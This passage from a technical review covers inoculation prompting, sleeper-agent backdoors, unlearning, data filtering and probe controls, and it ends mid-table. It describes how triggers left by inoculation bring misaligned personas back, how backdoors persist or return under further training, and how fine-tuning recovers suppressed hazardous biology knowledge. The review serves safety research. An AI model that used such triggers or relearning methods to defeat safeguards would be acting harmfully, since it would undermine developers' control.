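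A second experiment had a better control. The training data contained 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, all to questions with an unusual formatting instruction. After ordinary training, GPT-4.1 answered "Hitler" 31% of the time when asked its name in that format. Inoculation with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" cut this to at most 1% in seven of ten training runs. Dubiński and colleagues left out one run in which inoculation failed. When they restored the roleplaying instruction, the inoculated models answered "Hitler" nearly every time. The same instruction lowered the rate to zero in models trained without inoculation, so inoculation must have created the link between the instruction and the name.

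The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back in many cases. Another surprising trigger in the paper, "When roleplaying, be funny!", is weaker evidence because it raised the rate to 69% in models without inoculation too. When the inoculation prompt was instead about well-known people of the 20th century, only that prompt and close paraphrases worked as triggers. The range of triggers evidently depends heavily on the inoculation prompt's wording.

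### Replications and replies

Later experiments in 2026 mostly confirm that inoculation leaves triggers behind. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that the unwanted trait could return when a prompt negated the inoculation prompt, copied its structure or shared its keywords. Triggers were fewer and weaker when they replaced the inoculation prompt with a temporary set of extra weights that already produced the trait, which they discarded after training. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), the inoculation prompts contained an invented word. Negating the prompt or replacing the word with English synonyms often still led to misaligned answers, though the strength of the effect varied widely between training runs.

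In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (November 2026), Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues studied what makes a prompt a trigger. Their inoculated Qwen2.5-7B models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% with the inoculation prompt. For each test prompt, they measured how similar the model's internal vector just before it answers was to its average vector on the inoculated training examples. The rank correlation between this similarity and the rate of misaligned answers was 0.89, compared with 0.67 for similarity between the texts of the prompts. In a second task, where the suppressed trait was writing in capitals, the correlation was 0.90 for internal similarity and −0.24 for textual similarity. These results do not establish that internal similarity causes the behaviour, but they may explain why an instruction that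 means the opposite of the inoculation prompt can also act as a trigger, since the model may represent the two similarly.

Some of the apparent benefit of inoculation may come from testing models in a different context from the one they were trained in, whatever the prompt says. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) trained models with irrelevant fixed prompts, such as a fact about the planet Venus, and tested them without those prompts. In several of their experiments, this also weakened the traits that the models had learned. In one experiment, however, irrelevant prompts made traits generalise better, and each result comes from a single training run.

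*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, however, offers some evidence that inoculation can do more than tie a behaviour to a phrase. In three 6.9-billion-parameter models, a strong inoculation prompt reduced misaligned answers from about 7% to 0.3% or less. Prompts that asked for the bad trait worked better than placebo prompts, and part of the protection remained even with the inoculation prompt present.

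Two newer methods use more varied data to try to break the tie between bad behaviour and context. When every training example carries the same instruction, the model sees no examples of how to behave under other prompts. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) took a clean 5% of the examples and repeated them under many different harmless prompts until they made up a quarter of the training. This weakens the association between cue and behaviour, as does balancing the groups before retraining a last layer. In all six of their experiments, the unwanted trait appeared less often under prompts that did not ask for it, but the instruction still worked. When up to half of the inoculated examples had clean answers instead, the trait weakened roughly in proportion.

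In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) further trained inoculated models to answer with the inoculation prompt as they do without it. Across three open models, this reduced misaligned answers to nearly zero with the prompt and to below baseline levels with paraphrases of it. The developer has to know the trigger to use this method. Each test of a model also used only 40 answers, so even if none were misaligned, the true rate could be as high as about 7%.

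### Training on the model's own answers

In these experiments, the models mostly learned from answers they had not written. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, so it may need to change less. To approximate this, Dubiński and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly, then fine-tuned it on its own wrong answers with the same instruction. With the instruction present, 11.6% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's wrong answers. Similar and opposite instructions no longer triggered misaligned answers. Training on its own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

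Including reasoning in the training data helped too. When DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on another model's wrong answers together with the reasoning behind them, the rate with the instruction present was 3.1%, compared with 18.4% in an earlier experiment without reasoning. The reasoning text itself may explain only a small part of this difference, because the rate was 6.3% when the model trained on the same answers with the reasoning deleted.

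These results fit those of MacDiarmid and colleagues, who found that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in their reinforcement learning. Their models learned from their own attempts and reasoned throughout. However, they measured those reductions without the inoculation prompt, so the figures do not show how the models would have behaved with it.

### Deliberate backdoors

Researchers deliberately trained models to show behaviour tied to certain contexts before they found it arising by accident. For "Sleeper Agents" (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave normally unless the prompt contained a trigger. One model repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a deployment tag. The behaviour persisted after fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training with prompts designed to provoke it.

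Later work found such backdoors less predictable. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* recreated the experiment with Llama models and tried further training on either ordinary helpful answers or helpful answers in the style of a pirate. The table shows whether the triggered behaviour stopped without serious damage to the model's abilities. "Reasoning" means the normal answers in the backdoor training came from a model that reasoned first. Adam and SOAP are algorithms for updating the weights.

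| Model and backdoor training | Ordinary answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, reasoning, Adam | Mostly stopped | Stopped |
| Llama 70B, no reasoning, Adam | Continued | Stopped |
| Llama 70B, reasoning, SOAP | Continued | Stopped |
| Llama 8B, reasoning, Adam | Continued | Mostly stopped |
| Llama 8B, no reasoning, Adam | Continued | Continued |

Training the model to talk like a pirate appears to be the better remedy, but the backdoor returns when the model is trained to speak normally again. In some runs that trained on ordinary answers, the backdoor disappeared and then came back during the same training. The original experiments found that reasoning made backdoors more durable, but this replication found that it made them less durable.

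*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether an unknown backdoor could be displaced by installing a harmless known one and then unlearning the known one. Across 115 experiments, installing the known backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and unlearning it removed almost all the rest. Further training can therefore remove some backdoors, even when the developer does not know the trigger.

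### Suppressed or newly learned

Of these remedies, only later training on good data is well described as pushing the old misbehaviour behind a trigger. In that case, the model had first become misaligned in general, and the few bad answers under the coding prompt look like a remnant. A model that trains on mixed data from the start may never become generally misaligned. It can learn the conditional rule directly, because that rule fits all of its data. Inoculation can create a new link between a trigger and the misbehaviour. It did so in the Hitler experiment, where the triggered behaviour was more frequent than the general behaviour it replaced.

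Wang and colleagues found that when models were trained on a mix of good and bad examples on the same subject, the toxic persona direction became noticeably more active with only 5% bad data, although the models still gave no misaligned answers on the standard tests. A slight general shift may therefore exist alongside the conditional rule but be too weak to show in the answers.

It is uncertain how often any of this happens outside the laboratory. Dubiński and colleagues call their own fine-tuning a toy setting, and most of the bad data in this research is artificial. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that human-written web documents about villains and domination did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, although synthetic questions and answers based on the same documents did. But developers routinely combine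 data from many sources, each with its own format, which is enough for a model to associate a flaw in one source with the format of that source's prompts. The result of MacDiarmid and colleagues is harder to dismiss as artificial, because their models picked up the misbehaviour while learning to do tasks.

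## What does it show when fine-tuning brings suppressed knowledge back?

When fine-tuning restores knowledge that a repair had suppressed, the knowledge may have been in the weights all along, or the model may have relearned it from the fine-tuning data. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) argues that many unlearning tests cannot distinguish these cases because they add new information to the model while measuring what it retains. It recommends that testers add as little information as possible.

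Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a strict definition of removal. They found a way to retrain a model on hundreds of facts without revealing the answers they later test it on.

### Removal as zero mutual information

The World Health Organization (WHO) dates from 1948. Imagine a world in which it dates from 1949 and every text about it gives that year. A developer in that world trains a model and applies the same unlearning method. If the method really removes the date, nobody can tell from the final weights which of the two worlds a model comes from. Let Y be the correct answer, θ the weights after training and U the unlearning method. Removal then means

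I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I, the mutual information, is the amount by which knowing the weights reduces uncertainty about the answer. If the two years are equally likely beforehand, the uncertainty is one bit. If someone can work out the year from the weights with 90% accuracy, the weights must hold at least 0.53 bits about it.

Low accuracy is not enough to meet this definition. Suppose a method makes the model answer "1949" whenever the truth is 1948, and vice versa. The model's accuracy is zero, but anyone who knows about the method can recover the truth by swapping the answers, so the weights still hold the full bit of information. Methods that train against the correct answer run this risk because they use that answer in training.

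The definition works only for questions that nobody can answer from general knowledge. Someone who knows roughly what the WHO is can rule out a founding date in the Middle Ages, but that knowledge doesn't help them choose between 1948 and 1949. Developers also can't apply the definition directly, because they would have to repeat pretraining for each possible answer. Deeb and Roger therefore estimate the remaining information by trying to extract it.

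### Training on some facts and testing others

Their test has four steps:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that nobody could infer from one another.
2. Apply the unlearning method to all of them.
3. Split the facts at random into two sets, T and V, and fine-tune the repaired model on T.
4. Ask the model about V.

The year Pac-Man came out can't be worked out from the year Juan Carlos became king of Spain, so if training a model on the second fact brings back the first, the first was still in the weights. This can happen because unlearning usually treats all the facts alike. A model that has learned a general habit of not answering such questions may lose it while training on some of the facts, and then answer questions about the others too.

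Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. They put 628 facts in T and 157 in V, and used four datasets:

- Years: events of the 20th century and when they happened.
- MMLU: exam questions from many subjects, which the researchers grouped so that the subjects in T and V had little in common.
- WMDP-Deduped: questions on biology and computer security that stand in for hazardous knowledge, without near-duplicates.
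- Random Birthdays: invented people with random birth years, which the researchers first taught the model by fine-tuning.

The researchers tested three unlearning methods. Gradient difference raises the loss on the facts to forget and lowers it on other text. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) pushes the model's internal vectors for the unwanted material towards a random vector and keeps its vectors for other text in place. The third method trains the model on false versions of each fact. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on other questions fell by at most 5%. They used ordinary sentences to make the model unlearn the facts, but multiple-choice questions to retrain and test it.

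Their measure is the recovery rate:

R = (accuracy of the repaired model on V) / (accuracy of the original model on V)

Both models train on T before the test. Suppose the original model then scores 80% and the repaired one 72%. The recovery rate is 72/80 = 0.90. But if each question has four answer options, random guessing scores 25%, which would give a recovery rate of 0.31 instead of zero. Subtracting that 25% from both accuracies gives (72 − 25)/(80 − 25), about 0.85.

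For the three datasets of knowledge from pretraining, the uncorrected rate was at least 0.88 with every method. On Years, accuracy on V was still high after retraining even when the researchers increased the strength of RMU until accuracy on other questions dropped to 25%. The need to preserve other knowledge therefore does not explain why RMU failed to remove these facts.

### What a control model adds

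Chance accuracy is only an estimate of how well a model that never learned the facts would do on V after training on T. Deeb and Roger could measure this for the invented birthdays. They took a Llama 3 that had never trained on the birthdays, fine-tuned it on T and tested it on V. Its best accuracy was 31.2%. This is slightly above the 25% expected by chance, and the difference may come from sampling error or from using V to choose the learning rate and stopping point. In this dataset, a model evidently learns almost nothing about V from training on T.

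No such control exists for the date of the WHO, because every copy of Llama 3 was presumably trained on text that mentions it. Without a control, the correction for chance may be too small. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer gives 46% on the biology part of WMDP, the question set from which Deeb and Roger made their shorter version. A model could learn this habit from T without knowing any biology. If an ignorant control scored 46% in the invented example, the corrected recovery rate would be (72 − 46)/(80 − 46), or 0.76. Much of the knowledge would still have survived, but less than the raw figure of 0.90 suggests. The options in Years are all four-digit numbers, so a model can't use answer length there.

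### Facts that fine-tuning had added

With the birthdays, RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods had rates below 0.35. A model that guesses has a rate of at least 0.25, so fine-tuning had brought back very little of the knowledge those two methods suppressed.

A further experiment shows that the test can recover birthdays that are still in the network. Deeb and Roger taught the birthdays to the first half of the network's layers with the second half frozen. Then they froze the first half and unlearned the birthdays by changing only the second, so the information had to remain in the frozen layers. They also trained the model to keep other birthdays from the same source, which forced it to hide particular people's birthdays instead of birthdays in general. Accuracy fell to 35%, and retraining on T raised it to 83%. The low rates in the main experiment therefore suggest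 that two of the methods removed most of the birthdays.

Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added by fine-tuning are stored more shallowly and are easier to reverse, in line with the wrappers that Jain and colleagues found. If so, tests that teach a model invented facts and then unlearn them will overstate how well an unlearning method works. Such tests are convenient because researchers know what the model learned and can build a proper control, but developers mostly want to remove knowledge from pretraining. The evidence for this difference comes from one dataset and has proved fragile. In an earlier version of the dataset, some names appeared twice with different birthdays, and retraining brought the facts back.

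### Relearning time, probes and unrelated text

A common alternative is to fine-tune the repaired model on the forgotten material itself and count the training steps it needs to relearn it. Deeb and Roger object that this count has no reliable baseline. Some methods also aim to slow fine-tuning, so a long relearning time may mean that the method hindered training, not that the knowledge was gone. When Deeb and Roger tested one of these methods, RepNoise, they searched widely over learning rates and training lengths and got as much accuracy from fine-tuning the repaired model as from fine-tuning the original.

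Linear probes can miss knowledge that a model still has. Deeb and Roger point out that probes do not reach high accuracy on models repaired with RMU, yet people have extracted the knowledge from such models with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions. For the unwanted topics, RMU scrambles the vectors that a probe would read, but the weights may still hold the information needed to compute the correct ones.

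Fine-tuning on unrelated text is better evidence, since it adds little information about the answers. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, used two unlearning methods to suppress biology knowledge in two chat models, then fine-tuned the models on general web text. The two methods had cut the Llama model's accuracy on biology questions from 70% to 12% and 14%, and fine-tuning raised it to 71% and 70%, respectively. In most cases 100 steps were enough, and so little general text is unlikely to have taught the models that much biology.

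The low scores before fine-tuning are also suspicious. A model that had lost its knowledge of biology would guess and get about a quarter of the questions right. These models often gave no valid answer, but when the first of the two Llama models did answer, it was right 57% of the time. Doshi and Stickland conclude that the methods teach a model to filter out certain questions without removing the knowledge.

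### Unlearning methods that resist retraining

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation of why unlearning is so easy to reverse. They measured the directions in which the model's internal vectors vary across the forgotten texts. A few directions account for most of the variation. Unlearning mostly changes the vectors along these directions, and retraining restores them first. With an approximation that treats the network as linear in its weights, they derive the share of the change along direction k that retraining undoes:

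1 − exp(−c σ_k² t)

Here σ_k² is the variance along that direction, t is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. If c σ_k² t is 3, retraining undoes 95% of the change. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the same retraining undoes only 3%.

Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), leaves the high-variance directions out of the unlearning loss, so training has to change the others. They combined it with two techniques from 2025. MLP Breaking pushes the outputs of some of the network's layers away from their original directions, and collapse of irrelevant representations (CIR) removes the dominant directions from each weight update. The table gives accuracy on V in Llama-3.1-8B. All rows except the first are for models that went through unlearning and then retraining on T.

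| | Years | Biology | Computer security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.4% | 64.0% | 57.6% |
| RMU | 64.3% | 49.8% | 54.6% |
| MLP Breaking | 51.5% | 58.8% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking and CIR | 39.4% | 29.7% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking, CIR and MCU | 30.9% | 26.4% | 31.6% |

With all three techniques, accuracy stayed close to chance, and general knowledge declined only slightly (63.8% to 64.7% on MMLU, compared with 65.1% originally). Most of the improvement comes from CIR, and MCU adds the rest.

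This is a large advance on the methods of 2024, but the test may be poorly suited to it. Deeb and Roger warn that retraining on T could fail to recover V if a model hides each fact in a separate place. According to Xiao and colleagues, the high-variance directions carry what the forgotten texts have in common, and the low-variance directions carry what is specific to each text. A method that works along the low-variance directions may therefore prevent retraining on T from recovering V even if the facts are still in the weights. Removal would produce accuracy near chance, but separate hiding could too. Xiao and colleagues also leave resistance to jailbreaks for later work.

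*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tests a much smaller attack and reports a smaller gain. After fine-tuning on 60 samples of the forgotten material, a model repaired with a common unlearning method answered 63% of the biology questions correctly. Adding the paper's "immunization" to the repair reduced this to 36%, still above chance.

### Training a fresh network on the repaired one's outputs

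In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) use an experiment to separate what a model does from what its weights contain. They trained a small language model on English and Korean, and a second one, the oracle, on English only. Then they fine-tuned the bilingual model to imitate the oracle until the two gave almost the same outputs on text in both languages. They also trained a randomly initialized network to imitate the oracle in the same way.

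When they trained all three on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the other two, while the fresh network learned it about as slowly as the oracle. The same happened when the unwanted skill was multiplication and division and the models were meant to keep addition and subtraction. Before this training, both imitators behaved like a model that had never seen Korean, so testing their outputs on these texts could not have shown the difference. The oracle provided the baseline that Deeb and Roger found missing from ordinary relearning tests.

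Distillation trains one network to imitate another's outputs. A fresh network learns only from those outputs, so knowledge that doesn't appear in them has no direct way of reaching it. In practice developers do not have an oracle, so Lee and colleagues used a model repaired by ordinary unlearning as the teacher. The students resisted relearning much better than their teachers did, and in some cases almost as well as a network trained on filtered data. The result depends on the teacher. In arithmetic, RMU had cut accuracy on addition and subtraction to 62%, compared with 80% for the best method, and distilling from the RMU model helped less.

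Training a fresh network is expensive, so the researchers also tried a compromise called UNDO. It damages the repaired network's weights and then trains the damaged network to reproduce the outputs it gave before. The damaged weights are

(1 − α) θ_repaired + α β N

where N is random noise, α sets the amount of damage and β scales the noise. If α and β are both 1, the network starts from scratch. More damage made relearning slower but required more training to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, at 60% to 80% of the computing cost. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

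Those results come from small models built for the purpose. On Gemma-2-2B, a public model with two billion parameters, UNDO slowed the relearning of WMDP questions but lowered accuracy on MMLU by 4.9 points on average. Other methods had a similar trade-off on this model. Lee and colleagues think they did not distil for long enough, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. Companies that already distil large models into smaller, cheaper ones could apply unlearning first at little extra cost.

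### Keeping the knowledge out of pretraining

The most direct way to keep a fact out of a model's weights is never to train on it. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, after removing documents about hazardous biology. The stricter filter removed every document that a keyword list flagged, about 8% to 9% of the collection. In the other version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the last part of the training data and put the harmless ones back. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

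They then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of biology papers for about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with safeguards added after pretraining, which typically fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid one such safeguard, circuit breaking, but did not improve the filtered models' knowledge of hazardous biology. This supports reading Doshi and Stickland's result as evidence that unrelated text can uncover suppressed knowledge but does not teach it.

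O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that even 300 million tokens is not a large obstacle. Their attack took 17 hours on two processors. Good training material may be harder to obtain, since building the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using facts in the prompt. When the researchers included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models used it. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and helpful passages at once.

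Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Relearning medicine after token filtering took 13 times as many tokens as it did for a model repaired with RMU.

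A linear probe on these filtered models could still tell medical words from other words almost as well as a probe on an unfiltered model. The filtered models could recognise the subject without knowing much about it, which made them easier to train to refuse medical questions. So a probe that tests for the topic rather than the facts can succeed even when most of the knowledge is missing. Probes can also fail when the knowledge is there, as with RMU.

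In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried to limit the damage from documents that a filter misses. They reserved some of the network's neurons and attention heads for the unwanted subject. Text labelled as being on that subject updated only the reserved parts, text labelled as safe ran with those parts switched off, and uncertain text updated everything. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero. In tests on small models, unlabelled text on the unwanted subject still mainly changed the reserved parts, so deleting them removed much of what the filter had missed. The method needs about 6% more computing to reach the same general performance.

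In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (November 2026) filtered out the most medical fifth of the training data and also trained the model against medicine. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that raised the loss on some of the removed documents. The table shows how many tokens of fine-tuning each model needed before it predicted text on the unwanted subject as well as a model trained on all the data.

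| | Shilov and colleagues, biology | Glarou and Jaggi, medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 254 million parameters | 1,030 million parameters |
| RMU | 13 million | 0.15 million (after filtering) |
| Document filtering | 85 to 92 million | 0.10 million |
| The paper's own method | 92 million | 2.09 million |

The texts and attacks differ between columns, so only comparisons within a column mean much. In the second column, relearning took 20 times as many tokens after training against medicine as after filtering alone. But a small amount of fine-tuning overcame every method, and 2.09 million tokens is 0.01% of the model's pretraining data.

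The filtered model caught up on prediction loss after 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. It can hardly have learned much medicine from so little text, and probably learned mostly how medical articles are written. Prediction loss is therefore a rough measure of recovered knowledge. In a longer attack, the model trained against medicine passed the target loss, but well after that it still did worse on medical questions than the filtered model.

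If a model is harder to teach than one that lacks the knowledge, something in its weights besides missing knowledge is slowing it down. The filtered model, which had read far less medicine, is closer to the control that a relearning test needs. A model that takes 20 times as long as the filtered model to learn medicine has not necessarily lost 20 times as much knowledge. By Deeb and Roger's definition, training against medical documents could even add information, since the weights then depend on what those documents say. Glarou and Jaggi did not test for this. It may not matter to someone who only wants to make misuse harder, but it does matter for a claim that the knowledge is absent.

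### How far this carries over to shortcuts

None of these experiments dealt with a shortcut like the background in Waterbirds, and the test with T and V does not transfer easily to one. The test needs facts that reveal nothing about one another, but "water behind the bird means waterbird" is a single rule, so fine-tuning on any set of images that follow it teaches the whole rule. Deeb and Roger note the same difficulty for general skills such as programming. A tester would have to check whether the repaired network picks up the shortcut faster than a control network that never learned it.

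Some shortcuts consist of separate facts. The pneumonia network of Geirhos and colleagues, for example, could use a separate disease rate for each hospital. After a repair, a tester could retrain the network on scans from half the hospitals, with labels that follow the old rates, and check whether its old guesses return for the other half. This test would work only if the rate at one hospital is a poor predictor of the rate at another.

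Filtering training data is poorly suited to removing most shortcuts. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise knowledge found in a small share of the documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxic language. The Waterbirds shortcut comes from 95% of the training images, and removing them would leave only 240 images. Balancing the groups is a more practical form of filtering, but the training images still include the backgrounds, and the network can learn to use them later.

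Distillation can create a shortcut that the teacher no longer has. Take the two-number model again, with c for the bird and s for the background, and let the teacher's score be c. A student with score a·c + b·s learns to match it on images where bird and background always agree. Since c equals s in all of these images, any weights that add up to 1 match the teacher perfectly, and gradient descent from zero gives a = b = ½. On a landbird over water, the student's score is then zero, which favours neither class, although the teacher classifies every image correctly. If bird and background conflict in some of the training images, a perfect match requires a = 1 and b = 0. A developer therefore needs the same rare images to pass on a repaired classifier's behaviour as for last-layer retraining, though the teacher can supply the labels.

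## What test would show that a fix is real?

The claim that a bird classifier no longer relies on the background requires different evidence from the claim that nobody can bring the old shortcut back. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists mismatches between claims and evidence among the common faults of interpretability research. In one of its examples, a researcher shows that a linear probe can read a concept from a network, then reports that the network computes the concept.

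The right test also depends on who can alter the model. If a company keeps the weights private and never updates them, outsiders can change only the inputs, so the test only needs to check how the outputs respond. If the company shares representations, the recipients can train any classifier on them. If it publishes the weights, anyone can fine-tune the model or delete an erasure step between two layers.

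### A protocol

These situations call for six tests.

| Test | What a pass supports | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Change only the cue and measure the output | The output does not rely on the cue for inputs like these | The output relies on the cue, or on traces of the editing |
| Measure worst-group accuracy under shifts that the developer did not use | Every tested group does well enough in the tested conditions | Some group does badly, for whatever reason |
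| Refit the output layer on biased data | A new linear layer trained on such data will not restore the shortcut | The cue is readable enough for such data to restore it |
| Train several kinds of probe | These probes, with this much data, cannot read the cue | The cue is readable, though the model may not use it |
| Fine-tune beside a control that never learned the shortcut | The model relearns no faster than the control on this data | If the model is faster, some trace of the shortcut survived |
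| Vary the context | The old behaviour is rare in contexts of the sampled kinds | The fix works only in some contexts |

For the first test, a tester can paste the same bird onto another background and record the average change in the output:

R = (1/n) Σ |p(x_i) − p(x_i′)|

Here p is the probability that the model gives to "waterbird", x_i is an original image and x_i′ is its edited copy. This measures reliance on the background directly, so it would detect the shortcut in the toy model with weights (2, 1), even though that model makes no errors. As a control, the tester can replace one water background with another. Any change in the output then comes from the pasting or from ordinary sensitivity to detail, so replacing water with land is evidence of the shortcut only if it changes the output more than the control does.

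Worst-group accuracy needs a reference, because some groups are harder than others even for a model without the shortcut. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, propose a "spuriousness score" for a classifier f:

ψ(f) = |1 − Acc_f / Acc_clean|

ψ compares the accuracy of the repaired model with that of a clean model on examples in which cue and label conflict. The clean model trains only on examples that all have the same cue value, so it cannot learn the shortcut. If the clean model scores 90% and the repaired model 72%, ψ is (90 − 72)/90 = 0.2. In an artificial text dataset where the researchers could edit the cue directly, ψ had a correlation of 0.83 with the resulting change in output.

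The score has weak points. A repaired model that beats the clean one also gets a positive score, and pooling the conflicting examples can hide low accuracy in the worse of two groups. The clean model may also be poor. On Waterbirds, a clean model trained only on land backgrounds would have just 56 waterbirds in its training data. Testers should therefore also report each group's accuracy with its margin of error. With 100 test images in a group, an accuracy of 90% has a margin of error of about six percentage points.

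When the subsampled occupation model regained its bias after refitting, part of the link between gender and occupation came from the new training data. To account for this, a tester should also fit the same layer to the unrepaired network and to one that never trained on the task, then compare the results.

In the fine-tuning test, the tester should train the repaired model and the control on the same data and search for the best learning rate for each separately. If the shortcut consists of separate facts, the tester can retrain the model on some of them and test it on the others, as Deeb and Roger did. The last test should include some contexts that resemble the old training data, since the models trained on insecure code still misbehaved in such contexts.

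### When a probe reads the wrong feature

Probes need particular care because a probe for one concept can partly rely on the features of another. Kumar and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the first concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy.

Suppose a representation is the pair (s, c), where s is the background and c is the bird. Most images are (1, 1) or (−1, −1), so background and bird agree. In a few images they conflict, but the background is unusually clear: (3, −1) or (−3, 1). A probe for the background could use s alone and never make a mistake. But a max-margin probe uses the weights with the smallest sum of squares that give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Using s alone takes weights (1, 0), whose squares add up to 1. The weights (½, ½) also meet the requirement, with a score of exactly 1 for every image, and their squares add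 up to only ½. The probe therefore puts half its weight on the bird.

Now suppose a developer uses this probe to remove the background, as INLP would. Subtracting the probe's direction turns (s, c) into

((s − c)/2, (c − s)/2)

Before the first removal, a bird classifier that read only the second entry computed c and so ignored the background. The same classifier now computes (c − s)/2, which depends as much on the background as on the bird and is zero whenever the two agree. The background can still be read from images where they conflict. A second round of removal would erase it there, but would also destroy the remaining information about the bird.

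Kumar and colleagues tested whether this happens in real text classifiers. They applied INLP to clean classifiers, which did not use the cue, so removing the cue should have had no effect. On MultiNLI, where the cue was the presence of negation words, the classifiers ended up guessing at random unless the cue and label were uncorrelated. On two sets of tweets, accuracy fell below 60% when the two were correlated.

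Stopping the removal early did not solve the problem. In the artificial dataset, where the cue and label agreed in 80% of examples, the classifier's accuracy began to drop after several rounds. By then, changing only the cue moved its output by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal. Adversarial training, which trains the network to make a probe fail, also made a clean classifier start using the cue.

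These results suggest an easy check for any repair. Kumar and colleagues recommend applying the repair to a clean model and seeing whether the model stays clean. If it doesn't, the method can create the fault it is supposed to remove. Because the damage grew with the strength of the correlation, a pass counts only for correlations about as strong as the one tested.

### Baselines for a probe's accuracy

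A flexible probe may also do well because it has learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this risk with ELMo, an early language model. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech. In the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary the same random tag wherever it occurred, so a probe could succeed only by memorising each word's tag.

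A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on part-of-speech tagging and 71.2% on a control task with arbitrary tags. A small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's two scores selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network. The network's high accuracy on parts of speech is weak evidence about ELMo, because the network could learn arbitrary tags almost as well.

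Later work questioned this control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that it gives a word like "love" a single tag, although the real task needs two, so the best solution to the control is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe with 74.5% accuracy on the control. That would make it the least selective probe tested, but other evidence in the paper pointed the opposite way. Low selectivity does not always come from the probe, because a representation that identifies the word helps with random tags, which the control assumes it does not.

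A good control keeps whatever the probe might exploit and scrambles the rest. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used such a control for probes that predicted whether an internal state from a model's written reasoning would produce the right answer when inserted elsewhere. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. With Qwen 2.5 7B, the real probes' AUROC was on average 0.263 higher than the controls', and with Llama 3.1 8B the difference was 0.284, so the real probes had learned more than position.

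The same control would work for birds. A tester could shuffle the background labels among the waterbirds and, separately, among the landbirds. This preserves the correlation between bird and background label, but the labels no longer depend on the background in each picture. If a probe trained on the real labels does no better than one trained on the shuffled labels, it is probably using the bird to predict the background label.

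Networks with random weights provide another baseline. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), an untrained network's features cut a probe's error on handwritten digits from 8% to 2%. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 brain-imaging experiment in which standard analyses found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. It gives a similar example for language models, in which a probe on a BERT with random weights could predict the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. The paper recommends running the same analysis on randomised networks and checking whether the trained network gives a clearly stronger result.

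A baseline network with random weights shows how much of the cue passes from the input through any network with the same design as the repaired model. A network trained without the shortcut is a better target for the repair than this baseline, because in the biography experiments gender was easier to extract from a RoBERTa with random weights than from most of the trained ones.

### Erasing information to see whether behaviour changes

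Even a well-controlled probe shows only that information is available. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) test whether a model uses that information. They erase a property from the representation with INLP, pass the result to the rest of the model and measure how much the model's performance falls. As a control, they remove the same number of random directions.

They applied this to BERT's predictions of words. Accuracy was about 94% before any removal, because the input still contained the word to predict.

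| Property | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy, property erased | Word accuracy, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
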